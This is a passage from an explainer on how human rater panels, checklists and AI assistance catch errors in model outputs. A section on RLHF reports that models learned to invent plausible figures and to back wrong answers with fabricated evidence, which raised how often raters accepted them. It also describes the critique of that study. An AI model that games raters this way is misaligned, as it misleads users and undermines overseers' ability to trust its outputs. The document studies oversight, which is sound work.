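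The pooling rule matters here as much as the choice of raters. Suppose the earlier panel of one pharmacist and four generalists reviews a set of answers, 20% of which omit the warning. If the developer rejects an answer after any report, about 6% of the accepted answers will lack the warning. With a majority vote, the figure is 19%, barely below the 20% expected with no review. A reward model trained on the majority's verdicts would learn to score answers without the warning as acceptable.

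Rejecting every answer in which any rater reports an error also discards 23% of the sound ones. This may matter less in training than in publishing, because a model can quickly write more answers. False alarms do more harm if they follow a pattern. For example, raters who wrongly object to cautious answers will train the model to sound confident, however many answers it writes.

Reinforcement learning can make an error more common even if no rater wants it, because it trains the model to produce more of whatever scores well. Suppose a model doesn't know the dose of a drug and can either admit this or invent a plausible figure. Raters prefer the figure unless they realise it is invented. If they realise this 20% of the time, the invented figure wins 80% of comparisons, and training will encourage the model to invent. If counting a pharmacist's reports raises the detection rate to 80%, the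 invented figure wins only 20% of comparisons, and training will discourage inventing.

### Does RLHF teach models to mislead raters?

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens with real people. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The team hired 35 people with experience of reading tasks, many of them teachers, writers or editors, who could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the other task, a model wrote a short program, and ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge it. They could run the program on their own test cases. The raters in both tasks judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which.

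RLHF barely improved the models' accuracy, but people approved their outputs more often. The table shows how often raters missed an error by accepting a wrong output. Wen and colleagues call this the false positive rate.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | Wrong outputs accepted after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model trained on judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% |
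| Reading, reward model trained on general chat preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, reward for passing two simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The paper's headline figures are the increases of 24.1 percentage points in the first row of the table and 18.3 in the last. They mean that the raters' detection rate fell from 59% to about 35% on the reading task and from 70% to 52% on programming. Raters used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it, so less effort doesn't explain the fall.

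After RLHF, the wrong outputs were harder to recognise. The reading model supported its wrong answers with more convincing invented or selective evidence, and contradicted itself less. Wrong programs became harder to read and often passed all of the few tests the raters wrote, whereas before RLHF they had usually failed the first one. A rater with more time or skill might have written harder tests, but the team didn't vary the raters' ability, so the study can't show how much a better panel would have helped.

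Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the team's code for training the reading model and found what they consider major bugs. The reward model was not given the passage, so it could not check whether an answer was right and could reward only arguments that sounded good. The model being trained was given only the opening of each passage, which they estimate was too little to determine the answer in more than 85% of cases. Training under these conditions could teach the model little except how to sound convincing.

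Chandna and colleagues then used the full passages to repeat the training for the second row of the table, but they could not reproduce the effect. The model's accuracy rose from about 49% to 72% as its reward rose, instead of staying flat.

This is strong evidence against the original result for that row, but it isn't conclusive. Chandna and colleagues also switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before it answered. When they kept these two changes but cut the passages again, the model learned little, yet its accuracy still didn't fall as its reward rose, so the longer passages can't be the only reason the original effect disappeared. They did not repeat the part of the study with human raters or rerun the training behind either headline figure. The reward model in the first row had the same blindness to the passage. In the programming task, the training code cut off about a third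 of the problem descriptions, but the critics doubt that this explains most of the effect.

Wen's team replied that they had deliberately withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long text. This setup is unconvincing as a model of ordinary RLHF, because the paper did not mention it and a careful developer would avoid it. It better represents a panel that lacks the knowledge to check an answer. Four generalists who have never heard of the interaction between ibuprofen and warfarin would judge an answer about the two drugs much as they would judge an argument about a passage they haven't read. If their verdicts decide the reward, being right about the drugs will add little to a model's reward, but sounding right can increase it. Wen's team also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct, and those models misled people far less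 often when they were wrong.

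## Can training, checklists or AI assistance replace a change of panel?

A developer whose raters keep missing the same errors may not need to hire different people. It could be cheaper to train the existing raters, give them a checklist, or have an AI model point out possible faults.

The ibuprofen example shows how well such a measure would have to work. A pharmacist and a statistician together have a 94% chance of reporting the missing comparison group, against 64% for two pharmacists. To match the mixed pair, a checklist would have to raise each pharmacist's detection rate $p$ from 40% to a level at which

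$$1 - (1-p)^2 = 0.94$$

which gives a $p$ of about 76%. A checklist that asks "Did the study have a comparison group?" could plausibly do this, because pharmacists know what a comparison group is and may just not think to look for one. Asking statisticians about drug interactions would help less, since they would still have to find out which drugs interact. Any gain also has to be worth the extra false alarms.

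Training alone has a poor record, since the gain in Schroter's trial was no longer apparent six months later. A checklist doesn't rely on memory, because raters have it in front of them while they work.

### A checklist for beginners

In *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, Chauvin, Ravaud and colleagues (2019) gave a checklist to 119 people who had never reviewed a clinical trial, most of them physicians early in their research careers. Each completed an online training module and then checked one paper for nine faults. Eight were missing details that trial reports should include under the CONSORT guideline, such as how the researchers assigned patients to treatments. The ninth was a switched outcome, meaning the main outcome in the paper differed from the one the researchers had registered.

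The checklist split each missing detail into specific points, and the beginners answered yes or no to each. Experienced reviewers of medical evidence assessed the same papers to provide the right answers. The team then compared the beginners with the journals' own reviewers.

| | Beginners with the checklist | Journals' usual reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Missing details: detection rate | 86% | 20% |
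| Missing details: false alarm rate | 39% | 23% |
| Switched outcomes: detection rate | 61% | 11% |
| Switched outcomes: false alarm rate | 23% | 2% |

The paper reports specificity, the share of sound items that raters did not flag, instead of the false alarm rate. For missing details, specificity was 61% for the beginners and 77% for the usual reviewers. For switched outcomes, it was 77% for the beginners and 98% for the usual reviewers.

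The beginners raised more false alarms, but their reports were more likely to be right. Across all nine faults, 352 of their 593 reports were correct (59%), compared with 80 of 211 (38%) for the usual journal reviewers. Random objections would have been right about as often as the journal reviewers were, because 39% of the items were faulty. This comparison is a little unfair to the journal reviewers. The experienced reviewers counted a detail as missing only if its absence would seriously hinder a later review of the evidence, so a journal reviewer who asked for a less important detail would have been counted as raising a false alarm.

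The checklist worked much better for some faults than for others. The beginners caught 89% of the papers that lacked proper details of the trial's registration, and objected to only 5% of those that had them. They caught 97% of the papers that reported the treatment's harms inadequately, but also objected to 92% of those that reported them well, so an editor could learn almost nothing from these objections. During training, they had answered every question about registration correctly but only 41% of those about harms. A developer could use a similar test to find which checklist items raters can't apply, and then rewrite or remove those items.

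The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the checklist itself, because the beginners had a single narrow task and knew they were taking part in research, while the usual reviewers had a whole paper to judge and were not specifically told to check for these faults. However, the journals' reviewers, who averaged 2.5 per paper, together still caught far less than one beginner did.

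Checklists probably work better when people have to answer each item. Reviewers in Cobo's 2007 trial were free to ignore their checklist, and it had no clear effect. In contrast, scientists who had to answer 34 specific questions about a model's answers found many more invented references.

Checking that a detail is present is easier than judging whether it is right. A beginner can confirm that a paper describes its randomisation without noticing that the randomisation is biased. A generalist can check that an answer about ibuprofen mentions drug interactions but may not realise that the most dangerous one is missing.

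### Giving similar raters different jobs

A shared checklist directs every rater to the same faults. Software engineers have also tried scenario-based reading, in which each inspector on a team follows a procedure for finding a different class of fault. One might look for data that the document describes inconsistently, another for functions that would do the wrong thing, and a third for missing or ambiguous functions.

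In perspective-based reading, inspectors take different viewpoints, such as those of a user, a designer and a tester, and each produces something that a person in that role would need. An inspector reading as a tester, for example, drafts test cases and may realise that nobody can test whether a system responds "quickly".

In 1995, Porter, Votta and Basili tested scenarios with 48 graduate students in teams of three. Teams that used scenarios found roughly 35% more faults than teams that used a general checklist or no set method, and the checklist teams did no better than those with no set method. Inspectors who used a scenario found more of the faults it covered and no fewer of the others.

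Other researchers had trouble repeating this result. Fusaro, Lanubile and Visaggio found no evidence in 1997 that scenarios worked better, and Sandahl and colleagues found no advantage over a checklist in 1998. Both experiments were small and could have missed a modest benefit, but a developer should not count on a gain of 35%.

In 2000, Regnell, Runeson and Thelin tested more directly whether inspectors with different perspectives find different defects, as perspective-based reading assumes. Thirty students inspected requirements documents, ten from each of three perspectives. The groups did not differ significantly in how many defects they found or in which ones. If that is generally true, a team with three perspectives will find no more defects than a team whose members all share one.

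The students' similar education may explain this. A student who reads as a tester still has only a student's knowledge of testing. By contrast, the specialists in Nielsen's experiment who found extra problems with the telephone bank had worked with telephone systems.

Assigned roles should therefore help most with errors that raters can recognise but tend not to look for. One generalist could check a model's sums, another its references, and a third whether it has answered the whole question. But asking one of them to read as a pharmacist would probably not make them notice the false claim about COX-2.

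### What happens when the assistant is wrong

AI assistance can direct raters' attention and also give them knowledge they lack. In 2022, Saunders et al. at OpenAI trained a model to write critiques of summaries, and people who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws. OpenAI followed in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in code.

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) reports that CriticGPT made individual people better at the task, but that a person and the model together did no better than the model alone. The paper's own study tested what happens when an assistant is wrong. The team, mainly from Sampura Research and the University of California, Berkeley, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 crowd workers on 3,957 questions, such as whether a plan for a robot was unsafe or whether a model was being deceptive.

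Some workers had no help. Others saw up to three possible answers from the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, in random order, each with a short justification. In another condition, Gemini 3 Flash divided the question into parts and filled in the parts where its repeated attempts agreed. Workers then reviewed these answers and supplied the rest. Three workers answered each question in each condition, and the team used their most common answer.

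| | Correct without help | Correct with help |
|---|---|---|
| Help from Sonnet, all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Help from Sonnet, questions that Sonnet alone got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Help from Gemini, all questions | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Help from Gemini, questions that Gemini alone got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Overall accuracy barely changed because gains on some questions offset losses on others. Sonnet alone was right on 65.3% of the questions. On these, the workers who saw its answers did 7.3 percentage points better than those who had no help, but on the rest they did 16.1 points worse. The net change in points was

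$$0.653 \times 7.3 - 0.347 \times 16.1 \approx -0.8$$

The workers with no help were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions, and those with help on only about 7%.

If both effects stayed the same size, Sonnet's help would improve overall accuracy whenever it was right more than about 69% of the time. Shi and colleagues deliberately chose tasks that were hard for models, so help may well raise average accuracy on easier ones. But a panel checks model outputs to catch wrong answers, and Sonnet's help did harm on those.

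The robot plans come closest to a direct measure of detection. Workers recognised 89.7% of the detailed unsafe plans without help, but only 81.2% with Sonnet's help and 84.9% with Gemini's. Help also made them less likely to reject safe plans.

These comparisons are weaker than the number of judgements suggests, because the team ran the conditions as separate studies and has no record of assigning workers to them at random. Only 11 people judged the robot plans without help, so a few unusually careful workers could account for much of the difference. The effect also varied greatly between tasks. Both kinds of help raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about bias and fairness, but Sonnet's answers lowered it by 26 points on factual questions. The assistants could not search the internet, which probably made their help with facts worse.

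Even so, the workers' choices suggest that offering alternatives does little to protect people from a wrong answer. In the lie-detection task, when Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on the list was right, workers who picked from the list chose the right one only 11% of the time, much less often than if they had picked at random. They could not see how Sonnet had ranked the answers, so the wrong answer or its justification must have seemed more plausible.

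Earlier work by some of the same researchers supports this. In *Toward Human AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showing people a model's two best answers to questions on which it had low confidence raised their accuracy from 28.4% to 38.3%. The gain came mainly from people adopting correct suggestions, not from rejecting wrong ones.

Experts may have the same difficulty. In *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (2026), Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues compared teams that tried to reproduce published social science results and find errors in them. AI-assisted teams had no measurable advantage over human-only teams and detected fewer major errors.

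How the assistant presents its material may matter more than how much it provides. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found no overall benefit from several simple kinds of help, but in one of their two studies, showing people arguments for both possible answers made them more accurate when the model was wrong. Shi and colleagues cite a fact-checking study in which people relied on AI more sensibly when they saw the evidence it had found but not its verdict. For the ibuprofen answer, an assistant could find the relevant page of a drug reference and show it to raters without giving a verdict.

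### Does it help to judge first?

One way to protect a rater's independent judgement is to record it before the AI's advice appears. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in a randomised trial, reported in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*. The paper calls all 48 participants physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Participants classified recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Half saw the advice before they listened, while the others gave their own answer first and could change it after seeing the advice.

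The participants had read that the system was 96% accurate, but the researchers made it steadily worse. It was right on 90% of the recordings in the first block of ten, 60% in the next, then 50%, and finally none. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last.

Judging before seeing the advice did not help. In the last block, participants who had judged first ended up with 52% of their answers right, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. That difference could be due to chance (a rough 95% interval is about −2 to 27 points), so the trial does not show that judging first does harm.

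It does show that people gave up correct answers. Their unaided first answers did not get significantly worse over the four blocks, and in the last block they were more accurate than their final answers. The advice was always wrong by then, so anyone who changed an answer to agree with it made a mistake.

Only 12.5% of participants mentioned unprompted that the system was failing, and 37.5% did when the researchers asked whether it had changed. Each block repeated the same ten recordings in a different order, and by the end the system had reversed its original advice on nine of them. As a further sign that something was wrong, the researchers paired the sounds in the last block with images from other recordings. Participants became less confident in their own judgement before they lost trust in the system.

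The experts in *EduPanel* also rated the teaching videos from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI judge's scores, some of which were planted errors. But they mostly kept their ratings, changing 21% after seeing a wrong score and 17% after seeing one that was about right.

The paper concludes that experts often recognised a bad AI score without changing their own. That is not necessarily a failure, because an expert whose score is already right should keep it when the AI's is wrong. When experts did change a rating after seeing a planted error, they moved it towards the wrong score only 17% of the time, which amounts to about 11 of the 312 ratings overall.

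The experts' 44% detection rate is more worrying. They caught 55% of the planted errors that shifted the AI's original score by four points, but only 29% of those that shifted it by two. A developer who compared only the experts' scores before and after would miss many of these catches too, because an expert can object to the AI's score without changing their own. Asking raters separately whether the AI is wrong is better.

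The instructions may be one reason these experts were harder to mislead than the participants in Schlicker's trial. The researchers had warned the experts that the assistant could be wrong and asked them how far they agreed with each of its scores. The tasks were also very different, so the two studies can't show how much such a warning helps.

Feedback may also be important. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), people who received no feedback were less easily persuaded by false claims than by true ones. But those who had seen false claims later trusted the assistant just as much as people whose assistant had been helpful. A developer could occasionally plant errors in an assistant's advice and then tell raters which ones they missed.

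### AI models as members of the panel

An AI model can also rate outputs itself instead of helping the raters. The most favourable evidence comes from *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026). The study used 124 draft papers and 134 human reviews from a Harvard service that pays academics to comment on papers before authors submit them to a journal. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the same papers, and GPT-5.5 compared the reviews.

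King and Worthington report that the AI's review ranked above the human one in 87% to 100% of pairs, overall and in every area they considered. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that former journal editors who did not know which review was which also preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases.

A judge's preference for one review does not show that it found more errors. The Harvard service asks reviewers to be comprehensive and helpful, and not to stop when they find a fatal flaw. For example, one review of a drug trial might make ten sensible suggestions about the tables and the writing, while a shorter one makes three points, including that the randomisation is biased. A judge may well prefer the longer review, although only the shorter one would stop an editor from publishing an unreliable result.

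The same problem affects a survey at AAAI-26, an AI conference where every paper sent for full review also received an AI review. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports 5,834 responses, which rated the AI reviews above the human ones on several criteria, including technical accuracy. The respondents were authors, reviewers and organisers, none of whom had a list of the papers' errors.

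King and Worthington's result on incorrect claims is more informative. The AI reviews contained incorrect claims at about a third of the rate of the human reviews and cited no invented sources. This suggests that a good AI reviewer raises fewer false alarms than a well-paid expert, but it doesn't show what share of real errors either one catches.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, most of them from *Nature Communications*. For each criticism, they decided whether it was correct, whether it mattered, and whether the reviewer had given enough evidence for it. GPT-5.2 scored 60.0% on a measure combining all three, compared with 48.2% for each paper's best-rated human reviewer.

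That score measures the quality of the criticisms, not their number. The team limited the AI reviewers to five criticisms per paper. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 criticisms and the human reviews 8.8, so a human reviewer could have raised more valid points and still scored lower. Unlike King and Worthington, Kim and colleagues found that AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best-rated human. Their study used older models and had human specialists as judges, and either difference could explain the conflict.

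### Do people and AI models miss the same errors?

An AI rater is most useful to a panel if it catches what the people on it miss. Kim and colleagues found that about a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were about issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. But the AI reviewers were particularly likely to misunderstand the conventions of a specialised field, lose track of long papers with many files, and exaggerate minor problems.

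AI reviewers seem best at catching errors that anyone could find with enough patience. Stanford HAI's interview *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* gives the example of a number in a table that does not match the text. Cole's participants nearly always missed this kind of discrepancy. A model could therefore be a good way to check the patient numbers in the ibuprofen answer, which a pharmacist and a statistician may both skip.

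Models can also supply subject knowledge that a panel lacks. One video in the *EduPanel* study placed DNA copying in the first stage of meiosis, although it happens before meiosis begins. The AI judge pointed this out, but all 12 experts had accepted the explanation as essentially correct. They were experienced teachers but not necessarily biologists, and one reported not knowing enough to judge. A biologist might also have caught the error.

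But people and models share many mistakes. In Shi's study, the workers without help were wrong on 37.5% of the questions and Sonnet on 34.7%. Both were wrong on 22% of the questions, compared with the 13% expected if their errors had been independent.

Errors were more strongly correlated between Sonnet and Gemini (0.60) than between people and a model (0.41). The workers were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than Gemini did on seven of the eight sets of questions. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in reviews, where pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, compared with 3% for pairs of human reviewers.

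This matters more for rating model outputs than for reviewing papers written by people, because a model that rates another model's answer may have learned the same false information that caused the error. Adding one AI rater to a human panel could be well worth it, but a second would probably add less.

The panel also needs a way to decide who is right. Someone who always knew whether to believe Sonnet or the workers would have answered 78% of Shi's questions correctly. The team tried many rules for choosing between people and models, most of them based on how confident each was. On average, even the best rule for each combination did 0.3 points worse than using the more accurate of the two.

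Human raters who read the same AI report may start to miss the same errors. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* therefore argues that it can be better for a journal to show an AI's assessment to only one of its reviewers. Suppose that each of two reviewers has a 40% chance of noticing an error alone. A reviewer who reads an AI report that names the error confirms it 90% of the time, but one who reads a report that omits it has only a 20% chance of noticing it. If the reviewers are otherwise independent, the chance that at least one reports the error is as follows:

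| Who reads the AI report | Error the AI found | Error the AI missed |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 64% | 64% |
| One reviewer | 94% | 52% |
| Both reviewers | 99% | 36% |
| One reviewer, after both have submitted their lists | 96% | 64% |

With these invented figures, showing the report to both reviewers is better than showing it to just one if the AI finds more than about three quarters of the errors, but not otherwise. Showing it after both have submitted their lists is better still unless the AI finds nearly all the errors, though it takes more time. As with meetings, the original lists have to be kept, or reviewers may give up a correct judgement because the AI disagrees, as participants in Schlicker's trial did.
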